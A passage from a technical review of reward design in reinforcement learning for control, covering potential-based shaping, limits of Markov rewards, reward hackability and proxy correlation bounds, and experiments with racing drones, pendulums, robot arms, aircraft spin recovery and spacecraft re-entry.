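because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term on the right fades to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which no policy can influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. The extra term kpv in the cart's cost cancelled for the same reason.

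Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added term does not have this form, then for some plant and some original reward, every policy that is optimal with the term is suboptimal under the original reward. That plant need not resemble the designer's, so a bonus of another form may be harmless on a given robot, but there is no general guarantee that it will be.

Two common training habits void the guarantee even when the formula is right. The first is leaving the potential of the final state nonzero. If a robot falls and the episode stops, γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero, so the designer must set the final state's potential to zero. With Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, a robot that falls 3 m from the goal must then receive about +3 on its last step. A designer may well leave this out because it looks like a reward for falling, but without it the shaping adds a real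 penalty for ending far from the goal.

The other habit is clipping negative rewards to zero. Clipping a reward for progress removes the penalty for retreating, so the reward has the same flaw as the one in the bicycle example.

The theorem concerns the best policy and does not guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling. That fits the theorem, since multiplying Φ by ten does not change the best policy.

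### Why a progress reward tracks weakly

A common reward for navigation is the reduction in error at each step, e(t) − e(t+1), where e is the distance to the target or reference. It penalizes retreating as much as it rewards approaching, so circling back to the same point gives zero total reward when there is no discounting. It lacks the factor of γ needed for potential-based shaping with Φ = −e, which would use e(t) − γe(t+1).

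The missing factor has a definite effect. In the discounted sum, each error after the first appears twice, with weight γᵗ and with weight −γᵗ⁻¹, so

Σ γᵗ(e(t) − e(t+1)) = e(0) − (1−γ)·(e(1) + γe(2) + γ²e(3) + …).

The starting error e(0) is a constant, and the rest is an ordinary tracking penalty with a weight of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for staying 10 cm off the reference is 0.001 per step, compared with 0.1 under a direct penalty of −e. If correcting the 10 cm error would add 0.002 per step to an effort penalty, the best policy doesn't correct it.

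Raising γ to 0.999, perhaps to make the robot plan further ahead, weakens the tracking penalty by another factor of ten. At γ = 1 only the first and last errors count, so a drone that wanders before arriving earns as much as one that follows its route. A designer who wants the full penalty can multiply the progress reward by 1/(1−γ) or penalise the error directly. Using the exact shaping term instead removes the penalty, so any incentive to track must come from other terms in the reward.

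### Tasks that no reward captures

Shaping starts from a reward that is already correct. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, a working assumption of reinforcement learning, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. If the hypothesis is true, a correct reward always exists. Most theorems on the subject are about Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

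Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each meaning, they found small environments with tasks that no Markov reward captures. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only position.

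A patrol robot illustrates their main counterexample. The robot drives round two posts in turn, A, B, A, B, and can pass each on the left or the right. To wear its tyres evenly, it should pass one post on the left and the other on the right, so it should follow either policy LR or policy RL. The alternatives, LL and RR, pass both posts on the same side. Whatever rewards the designer assigns to the four possible passes, the returns of LR and RL have the same sum as the returns of LL and RR, because each pair of policies contains every pass exactly once. So LR and RL cannot both score higher than LL and RR.

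Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The designer can therefore still get a good robot by rewarding left at A and right at B. But this reward ranks RL below LL and RR, even though RL wears the tyres as evenly as LR. A learner that starts near RL would have to pass through policies that wear the tyres less evenly to reach LR. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank all policies correctly, because training a robot rarely reaches the optimum.

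Tasks with no suitable reward are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with about four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. For any finite environment, their algorithm either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. The algorithm needs the environment's exact transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies, which a robot designer does not have.

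Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. This applies to domain randomisation, which relies on one reward suiting every simulated copy.

### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. The preferences compare probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything observed and done so far. Four of their five conditions come from the classical theory of expected utility:

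- Completeness: the designer can compare any two distributions, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some odds of A against C are exactly as good as B.

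The fifth condition is that putting the same first step in front of two histories may weaken the designer's preference between them, but only by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on that step alone. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, reproduces them.

The patrol robot violates the condition on time because the better turn at B is the opposite of the one taken at A. Changing the first turn reverses the preference at B, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

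Hard limits on averages violate independence. Suppose a delivery drone should fly as fast as possible while using at most 10 watt-hours per trip on average. Plan A takes 8 minutes and 10 watt-hours, and plan B takes 5 minutes and 14 watt-hours. A is better because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides between each of these plans and plan C, which takes 12 minutes and 4 watt-hours. Mixing A with C averages 10 minutes and 7 watt-hours, while mixing B with C averages 8.5 minutes and 9 watt-hours. Both mixtures stay within the limit and the one with B is faster, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues construct an abstract example of the same kind. Some designers therefore impose limits separately from the reward.

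Skalse and Abate prove a stricter result for tasks with several objectives, each with its own reward and return. If one Markov reward can reproduce a ranking that depends only on those returns, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. Suppose a designer judges a robot arm by the lower of its position score and its orientation score. One policy scores 4 and 0, another 0 and 4, and a third 1 and 1. The designer ranks the third policy highest, but a weighted sum with positive weights w₁ and w₂ gives it w₁ + w₂ and gives one of the other two at least twice as much.

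Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to combining total rewards over an episode, so it does not rule out the product of kernels that Ha and colleagues use for position and orientation. That product combines the two errors at each instant and is itself a Markov reward.

They prove a similar limit for risk aversion. A designer might prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average. The standard way to express this preference is to maximise the expected value of f(G), where G is the return and f is a curve that flattens as G grows. In general, no Markov reward on the original state can express this objective, because the value of saving another second depends on how many seconds the drone has already saved, and that total cannot be worked out from its position and speed.

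### Enlarging the state

The usual reply is that the state held too little information. If the patrol robot's state includes the side on which it passed the last post, a reward of 1 for changing sides expresses the task perfectly. Bowling and colleagues describe the general method, in which the reward for each step is the change it makes in the utility of the history so far. These changes telescope like the shaping terms, so they add up to the utility of the whole history. In the worst case, the state must then contain the whole history.

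A short summary of the past is often enough. For the risk-averse drone without discounting, the running total G is enough, because the step rewards f(G after the step) − f(G before it) add up to f of the final total, minus a constant. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet received it. The robot needs to remember only whether a request is outstanding.

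*Reward Machines* (2020) generalises this kind of memory. A reward machine has a finite number of modes, switches between them when certain events occur, and can apply a different Markov reward in each. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a marketplace, where it earns 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The machine's mode records the agent's progress, so standard learning algorithms work without modification. A reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a place.

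Objectives with different discount factors also require extra state. Suppose a robot discounts speed by 0.99 per step and joint wear by 0.999. After 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 decisions per second, wear counts about 92 times as much relative to speed as it did at the start. A reward that does not depend on elapsed time cannot reproduce this shift. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proves a general impossibility result and proposes adding one parameter to the state for each objective.

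Another option is to use a reward with several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such a reward can always pick out a chosen set of deterministic policies. For the patrol robot, one component could count left passes and another right passes, with a minimum required for each.

Some goals cannot be expressed by any reward, even one that depends on the whole trajectory. For example, a designer may want a security robot to choose at random between two routes each night so that it is unpredictable. A random choice earns the average of the two routes' returns, which is never higher than the larger of the two, so no reward can make randomising strictly the best policy. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that several objectives cannot be expressed by any function that assigns a number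 to each trajectory.

### Why safe proxies are so rare

Even when a correct reward exists, the designer may write a different one, called a proxy. The two rewards are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies include all stochastic ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the intended reward does and those that give every policy the same return.

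A proxy and an intended reward are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. At least when policies can have memory, an unhackable pair in which neither reward is constant must rank all policies identically. The two rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy, and they can be rescaled so that these earn 1 and 0 on both. Suppose some other policy earns 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the intended reward. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode, then follows either the best or the worst policy throughout, earns an average of 0.5 on both. It therefore ranks below the other policy on the proxy but above it on the intended reward. A suitably biased coin produces the same kind of reversal whenever a policy's two rewards differ, so every policy must earn the same on both rescaled rewards.

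The proof is harder for policies without memory, because a robot that tosses a new coin at every step behaves differently from one that tosses once and sticks with the result. Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Their result covers any set of policies that contains all small variations of at least one policy. It still holds when considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions.

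Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every intended reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

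The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the owner's reward. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the owner's reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the owner's.

A designer could use the finite case by letting training choose among, say, ten gaits that engineers have already tested, but not when training a neural network, because its parameters vary continuously and its actions usually include random noise.

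Hackability is also a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Any reversal makes a pair hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the policies. Suppose the cart's cost has a position weight of 1 and an effort weight of 0.1, but the designer actually wants an effort weight of 0.11. The best position gains are 3.16 for the first cost and 3.02 for the second. Each controller is better under its own cost, so the pair is hackable. Yet for a cart starting from rest a metre away, the true cost of the controller designed with the wrong weight is less than 0.1% higher than that of the right one.

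### Correlation under a familiar policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has some familiar behaviour in mind, such as ordinary human driving, and picks a quantity that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. They call this behaviour the base policy, and define a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the intended reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the intended reward than the base policy does.

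Another test case is a traffic controller whose proxy reward is average speed instead of commuting time. In ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But automated cars trained to maximize average speed block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation observed in ordinary driving provides almost no information about what happens when cars do.

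The definition leads to a bound. Let ΔJ be the new policy's gain over the base policy in the intended reward, averaged over time steps, and ΔJ̃ its gain in the proxy. Each is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

ΔJ ≥ (1/r)·(ΔJ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

where χ² measures how much more often the new policy visits certain states and actions than the base policy does. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that made up a fraction f of the base policy's time, in the same proportions, then χ² = 1/f − 1.

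When r = 0.9, a policy that stays within half of the familiar situations must raise the proxy by at least 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee that it is no worse than the base policy. The required gain rises to 1.3 standard deviations for a tenth of the situations and 4.3 for a hundredth. If the policy enters situations that the base policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. This is the case for a cart that races through the mark at 1.4 m/s when the base policy is a careful human driver.

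Laidlaw and colleagues recommend subtracting a penalty based on χ² during training, to keep the policy near familiar states. They prove that almost no limit on differences in action alone can guarantee an improvement. In their simulated insulin pump, whose proxy includes the cost of insulin, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Small differences accumulate in mechanical plants too. Without feedback, an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² moves the cart half a metre in ten seconds.

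### Learned rewards with small errors

The definition also covers reward models, which are trained networks that produce the reward. If a reward model fits new examples from its training distribution well, its output correlates with the intended reward under the policy that collected the data. But the robot then optimises that output and moves to other states, where the correlation may not hold.

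Fluri and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. Regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible return on the intended reward. How low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which the reward model reaches that level and a policy that is optimal for it still has high regret. Penalising the policy for departing from a reference policy does not remove the problem in general.

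Suppose a robot arm's reward model should output 1 for camera images of a successful grasp and 0 for all others. In one image out of 1,000, the gripper hovers between the camera and the object, and the model wrongly outputs 1. Its output is correct for all the other images, so its average error is 0.001. A policy that holds the gripper in that position earns the highest possible proxy reward and never grasps anything.

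If the average error were below 0.0005, the model could not be wrong by more than 0.5 about that position. For a position that appears in one image out of a million, the same guarantee would require an average error a thousand times lower. If the data never include the position, no test on similar data will reveal an error about it.

### What the theorems leave open about a particular robot

A designer can sometimes estimate the quantities in these theorems. To estimate r for a walking robot, the designer could ask several people to rate how well its existing controller does what they want in short clips, then compare their ratings with the proxy. Estimating χ² is harder. In an exact simulation without noise, two carts with slightly different gains may never share a state after the start. χ² is then infinite, even though an observer could hardly tell the carts apart. Laidlaw and colleagues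 train a second network to approximate χ², but the formal guarantee does not extend to the approximation.

The results on hackability, correlation and regret prove that bad policies with high proxy returns exist, or bound how bad such a policy could be. None of them includes a learning algorithm, so they don't show whether PPO would find such a policy from a given starting network in a given number of steps.

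Proving that a reward is hackable does not establish whether a trained robot will exploit it. For the humanoid with the twisted waist, neither the flawed reward nor the repaired one ranks every possible policy exactly as the designer would, so both are hackable, but the robot twisted its waist only under the flawed one.

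## Experiments that change only the reward

Researchers can find out which policy a reward produces in a particular learner only by training it. To compare two rewards fairly, they need to score the trained controllers on a measure independent of both rewards, such as lap time. If the learning algorithm or its inputs change along with the reward, those changes may account for the difference in scores.

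### Three objectives for a racing drone

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compares three substitutes for lap time as the objective for a quadrotor that must fly through seven gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Substitutes are needed because lap time gives a learner only one number per lap, and a controller cannot solve the full minimum-time problem while flying.

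Trajectory tracking needs a timed plan. Before the flight, a computer takes hours to find the fastest trajectory that a model of the drone can fly. In flight, the controller minimises the usual quadratic cost on deviations from the planned states and inputs over a short prediction horizon.

Path following, also called contouring control, keeps a planned curve but drops the timetable. The controller minimises

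Σ (e′Qe + ω′Rω) − ρθ,

where e is the deviation from the curve, ω is the drone's rate of rotation and θ is the distance it covers along the curve. Raising ρ makes the drone fly faster and stray further.

The gate progress reward, which uses no plan, is the reduction in distance to the centre of the next gate at each step, minus 0.01 times the rate of rotation. A collision gives −10 and finishing the race gives +10. As with any progress reward, a slow lap yields about as much as a fast one unless discounting or a time limit favours speed. Like tracking error, gate progress is a proxy for lap time, but it is a closer one.

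Song and colleagues used model predictive control for the two objectives with a plan and PPO for gate progress. Model predictive control uses a model to compute the best commands for the next stretch of flight, carries out the first command, and then repeats the process. All three controllers relied on the same simple model of the drone. The team tested them on that nominal model, in a simulation with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The simulated tests started from 50 random positions and included a 40-millisecond delay. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

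| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Path following | Gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Tracking a time-optimal trajectory gave the fastest laps when it worked, but such a trajectory uses all the available thrust all the time, which leaves none for corrections. The real drone left the planned trajectory and crashed immediately after launch.

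### Separating the objective from the optimiser

The table alone cannot show that the reward caused the difference in results, because the method in the third column also uses a different optimiser. Song and colleagues ran two more tests to separate the effects of the reward and the optimiser.

One test kept the tracking objective and changed the optimiser. PPO minimised the same quadratic cost as the predictive controller, with the same weights. It tracked less accurately on both simulated drone models, although it still flew the nominal one through every gate in 4.9 seconds. Both controllers failed on the realistic one. Reinforcement learning was therefore worse at optimising this cost, and it did not make tracking robust.

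In the other test, Song and colleagues kept PPO and changed the objective. They trained one policy on tracking and another on gate progress, both without domain randomisation. Both flew well on the nominal model. On the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate with low lap times. They attribute reinforcement learning's win in the race to a better objective rather than to stronger optimisation.

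The tracking objective doesn't include the gates, which affect only the plan, so a drone 30 cm from its planned position receives the same penalty whether it has moved into open air or towards the edge of a gate. The gate-progress reward subtracts 10 for a collision, and a policy that acts with some randomness during training will sometimes hit a gate if it flies close to the edge. Song and colleagues plotted the returns that the trained networks predicted from different positions. The predictions were low near the gate's border with gate progress, while with tracking they depended on how close the drone was to its planned position.

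This second test is the strongest evidence in the study, but it has two limits. The policy's inputs presumably changed along with the reward, because a policy needs the current reference or a clock to track a timed plan. The reference was also time-optimal, so it left no thrust for corrections, while any slower plan would have left some. The result therefore shows that tracking a time-optimal trajectory is fragile when the model is wrong, but not that a learner should never track a trajectory.

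### The case for keeping a trajectory

Song and colleagues report that an earlier team tracked a time-optimal trajectory on a real drone after planning it for less thrust than the drone could deliver. That controller succeeded every time, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, about 0.8 seconds slower than the gate-progress policy. An earlier path-following controller averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. These times are poor for a race, but in bridge inspection, a controller that succeeds every time would be well worth an extra 0.8 seconds.

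A planned trajectory also lets an engineer inspect the flight before it happens, measure the clearance at every gate, check the plan against the motors' limits and move a waypoint if something looks wrong. Song and colleagues acknowledge that control engineers favour the split between planning and control largely because each part's output is interpretable. The thrust limit is also easy to tune, because lowering it predictably leaves more thrust in reserve and slows the lap. A designer who wants a more cautious gate-progress policy can raise the collision penalty, but must then retrain the policy and test it to find out what changed. Training took Song and colleagues only about ten minutes, so testing takes most of the time.

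Path following is a compromise that others have since adopted for learned controllers. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers to fly a small simulated aircraft with a stuck rudder or aileron. They removed the timing requirement because an aircraft with a failed actuator may have to change its airspeed to stay stable, which can make a timed trajectory impossible to follow. They argued for this choice but did not test it against a timed reference.

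Gate progress is also still in use. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) combines it with a reward for passing each gate close to the centre. For a drone that flies by camera, the paper multiplies forward progress by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how squarely the camera faces the gate, but penalises retreat in full. At a factor of 0.5, flying a metre forward and a metre back loses half a metre's worth of reward, whereas the bicycle gained reward by riding in circles. The continued use of gate progress suggests that designers find it workable, but this is weaker evidence than another controlled comparison would be.

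### Leaving out the velocity penalty

Rewards for tasks that end at rest usually penalise velocity as well as distance from the target. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, tested whether the velocity term is necessary. They used PPO on seven simulated tasks:

- swinging up and balancing two different two-link pendulums with one motor each
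- balancing a pole on a cart, and a double pendulum on a cart
- hovering a quadcopter at a target
- moving a seven-jointed Franka arm to a target pose
- bringing a humanoid to a target position and stopping there

Each reward had the form r₀ − βe_v, where r₀ depends only on positions and angles, e_v is a squared velocity and β is the penalty weight. Five policies with different random seeds were trained for each weight. Success meant being close to the target and nearly at rest, so removing velocity from the reward did not make the test easier.

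With β = 0, the success rate on each task was between 87% and 100%. The longest uninterrupted stay at the target averaged from 6.7 seconds for the humanoid to 14.9 seconds for the arm. The policies had learned to brake without any penalty on speed, as the cart does under a cost with no velocity weight.

For each update, the program collected 600 steps from each of 4,096 simulated copies, compared with 24 steps from each of 2,048 copies for the humanoid in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Data from 600 steps usually include both the late braking and the overshoot that follows. When the learner has only 24 steps, it depends much more on its own predictions of later reward, and a direct penalty on speed might then help, though the study did not test this.

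Zhang and colleagues also optimised single trajectories for the two-link pendulums with a conventional numerical solver, and the velocity term did matter with this method. One pendulum stayed up for an average of 1.4 seconds without the term and more than 3 seconds when the term had a moderate weight. The other hardly stayed up at all without the term and reached 3.8 seconds at the best weight. They attribute this to the solver's equations, which can lack a unique solution when the cost omits velocity, making the search unstable. Their claim that classical gradient-based methods require velocity terms is too strong, because without one the first pendulum still stayed up for 1.4 seconds and the cart's quadratic cost has an exact solution.

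### An arm that would not keep still

Removing the velocity term worked only when the rest of the reward specified the target completely. The Franka arm has seven joints, but six numbers are enough to describe the position and orientation of its gripper. The arm can therefore swing its elbow while the gripper stays still, as a person can with a hand flat on a table.

The successful reward for the arm included a target angle for every joint. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward that specified only the gripper's position and orientation. With the velocity weight β set to 0, the arm brought its gripper to the right pose, but the elbow kept drifting. The joints were slow enough to pass the test in only 9% of time steps, compared with 76% under the complete target. Raising β to 0.001 increased the share from 9% to 78% and brought the average stay to 15.1 seconds.

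The repair worked because it didn't conflict with any other part of the reward. All elbow positions that keep the gripper in place receive the same reward, so even a tiny penalty on movement favours keeping the elbow still. A velocity penalty would not have fixed the humanoid's twisted waist, because a joint resting at its limit has no velocity.

These results appear to conflict with the drone study, in which the reward that specified less produced the better controller, but the two tasks have different requirements. A racing drone can pass through a gate in any way, so leaving its speed and exact path unspecified lets the policy adapt when the aerodynamics differ from the model. The arm's success test requires every joint to be still, so the drifting elbow counts as a failure even though the gripper is in place. An omission can also be harmless, as in the task of balancing a pole on a cart.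 The reward there contains only the pole's angle, and the test accepts any cart position on the track and any cart speed below 0.5 m/s.

### Velocity must still be observed

Zhang and colleagues then kept the reward at β = 0 and removed velocity from the policy's inputs. The table gives the average longest stay at the target for the six tasks with reported figures.

| Task | Velocity observed | Velocity hidden |
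|---|---|---|
| Two-link pendulum (pendubot) | 7.00 s | 0.0002 s |
| Pole on a cart | 7.81 s | 0.63 s |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 8.88 s | 0.02 s |
| Quadcopter | 10.09 s | 0 s |
| Franka arm | 14.86 s | 11.54 s |
| Humanoid | 6.74 s | 5.28 s |

The double pendulum still reached the success region in 99.5% of trials, but it swung straight through.

Their theorem explains the large drops. If no friction or other velocity-dependent force acts on the plant except through the policy, then a policy that has no memory, reads only positions and responds smoothly to them cannot make the plant settle at the target from all nearby starting states.

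For example, if the cart's acceleration is −4p, where p is its position relative to the mark, it behaves like a mass on a spring without friction. A cart that starts 10 cm from the mark swings forever between 10 cm on either side. Another smooth rule based only on position would change the shape of the swing but would not remove its energy. To brake, the cart has to push differently at the same point depending on whether it is moving towards the mark or away from it, and position alone does not distinguish the two.

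In the general proof, each state is a point whose coordinates are its positions and momenta. Suppose the plant settled from every state in a small region around the target. There would then be a region whose entire boundary flows inwards, so its volume would shrink. But without friction, and with forces that depend only on position, the motion preserves volume in this space, so the plant cannot settle from all of those states.

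The theorem does not rule out every way of removing the energy. Friction can remove it, and so can a lower-level motor controller that measures velocity. A policy with memory can estimate velocity from successive positions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the arm's smaller loss to its joint controllers and the humanoid's to its contact with the ground.

### Controls that chatter

In aerospace studies, leaving a motion-related term out of the reward has caused visible control problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026) used PPO to train a policy to recover a simulated F-18 from a flat spin, in which the aircraft falls almost level while rotating. The policy stopped the rotation and brought the angle of attack to its target, losing about 4,000 feet, but the elevator, ailerons and rudder switched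 rapidly back and forth.

Sayyed and colleagues attribute the chattering to the lack of a penalty on changes in the control commands. Their reward does penalise the square of each command, but a rudder that alternates between 10° left and 10° right incurs the same penalty as one held at 10°. The diagnosis is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the policy with the missing term.

This is consistent with the velocity study, because penalizing the plant's velocity is different from penalizing changes in the commands. A heavy aircraft can fly smoothly while its rudder chatters, since its inertia averages out the rapid forces. Zhang and colleagues measured whether the plant came to rest and stayed there, and a chattering controller could pass that test. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) points out that simulators usually do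 not model actuator wear, so switching between extremes may be the best strategy in simulation.

The problem can also be fixed outside the reward. That paper removes the smoothness term from the reward and biases the policy updates towards smooth behaviour, and it reports that this works better and speeds up learning. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) has the agent command changes in the control surfaces' positions instead of the positions themselves, after early tests produced noisy controls.

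Penalties on the plant's own velocity can still improve how it approaches a target. *Deep deterministic policy gradient with symmetric data augmentation* (2024) trains a controller to track bank angles in an aircraft and reports that penalising rotation rates reduces overshoot and oscillation, as a velocity weight does for the cart. A small overshoot followed by a long stay at the target has little effect on Zhang and colleagues' measures.

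### Rewards with steps in them

The spin-recovery reward has two phases. While the rotation rates are above 0.17 rad/s, it penalises only rotation. Below that threshold, it also penalises angle-of-attack error and adds bonuses of up to 11 per step when all three attitude angles are within about 1° of their targets.

This creates a drop in reward at the threshold. At the start of recovery, the angle of attack is 0.94 rad from its target. If it is still that far off when all three rates fall to 0.17 rad/s, the main terms of the reward fall from about −0.11 to −0.94 per step. Slowing the rotation therefore lowers the reward until the aircraft also corrects its angle. The later bonuses are large enough to make full recovery worthwhile, but a learner that has not yet found them has a reason to keep spinning slowly. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based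 Control* (2026), which uses a similar two-phase design, blends the phases with a smooth function because a sudden jump could disturb training, although this makes such a drop gradual rather than removing it.

Marquis and Farhood compared smooth and stepped rewards on their fixed-wing aircraft. Their standard smooth reward uses exponential kernels like those in the earlier work by Marquis and colleagues. The stepped version gives 1 for an error within a tight tolerance, 0.3 within a looser one and 0 otherwise. The stepped reward generally made performance worse, except in a design where a second network receives as input which actuator has failed and rescales the signals inside the policy network. Those policies performed almost as well as with the smooth reward. Marquis and Farhood give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

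*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* reports the opposite: sparse rewards led to faster learning and better final performance than shaped ones. However, the learner used hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever state the aircraft reached, so even early failures produce some reward. The task was also different, since it involved holding an attitude instead of following a path with failing actuators. In the same study, wider tolerances generally sped up learning but made tracking less accurate. Once the error is inside the tolerance, the policy has no incentive to reduce it further.

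Marquis and Farhood also corrected a more basic fault in the earlier reward, which penalised errors in yaw, the direction the aircraft's nose points. In a crosswind, an aircraft must point its nose partly into the wind to stay on its path. At an airspeed of 21 m/s with a 5 m/s crosswind, the necessary angle is about 14°, which reduces the yaw reward by 70% even when the aircraft is exactly on course. The new reward uses the direction of travel instead. Marquis and Farhood say that including this information improves tracking, but they do not measure the effect of this change on its own.

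### Reward variants for a spacecraft re-entry

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) list the rewards they tried before choosing one. The simulated vehicle descends from 93 km to 10 km using two flaps and thrusters. The controller must keep the vehicle's angle of attack and bank angle close to changing commands and its sideslip close to zero.

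They began with a negative squared error, which made it attractive to end an episode early by flying into a failure state. They tried penalties of 1,000 and 8,000 for doing so. A bonus for every step survived made flights much longer, but sometimes at the expense of accuracy. Rewarding low altitude at the end of an episode did not help. The version they kept is

max(0.001, exp(−2c)) − control cost,

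where c adds the squared errors after dividing the angle of attack error by 2° and the other two by 10°. A steady 1° error in the angle of attack reduces the tracking reward to 0.61, and a 2° error to 0.14.

Fabisch and colleagues describe this reward as strictly positive, but only the tracking part is. Using the thrusters at full power subtracts 1, as much as perfect tracking adds. A policy that tracks badly and fires the thrusters hard can therefore still increase its total reward by ending the episode early.

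They also dropped a penalty on how fast the vehicle's angles change, because following the commands often requires large changes. During re-entry, the vehicle must sometimes reverse its bank to stay on course, for example from 60° on one side to 60° on the other, and a penalty on the bank rate discourages this manoeuvre. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the target is stationary, so the right final velocity is zero. If the target moves, any velocity term should penalise the difference from the commanded velocity.

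The finished controllers' errors fit the shape of the reward. With randomised vehicle dynamics, the conventional controller had a median angle of attack error of 0.05°, but 2% of its errors exceeded 2.96°. The best controllers trained purely by reinforcement learning had medians of 0.10° to 0.12°, and 2% of their errors exceeded 0.80° to 0.86°. The kernel is almost flat near zero, so a steady error of 0.12° reduces the tracking reward by less than 1%, while one of 2.96° removes nearly all of it. Fabisch and colleagues wanted to avoid large errors and were willing to accept small ones, so the controllers succeeded by their standard. However, the comparison is between different kinds of controller, so we cannot tell from it how much of the pattern came from the reward.

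They call their early reward trials non-systematic, so the list is better evidence of what can go wrong than of which variant is best.

### Penalties that stop the task

A penalty of the right kind can still be so large that the robot no longer does the task. At the largest velocity weights that Zhang and colleagues tested, the arm's average stay fell from 14.9 to 1.5 seconds and the humanoid's from 6.7 to 0.09 seconds. One two-link pendulum and the double pendulum on a cart never succeeded.

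The best policy under the new reward may no longer do the task, or doing the task may still earn the highest return but have become too hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. PPO trains a network called a critic to predict returns by reducing its squared errors, so a few very fast movements with huge penalties can dominate the critic's training and make its predictions less accurate elsewhere.

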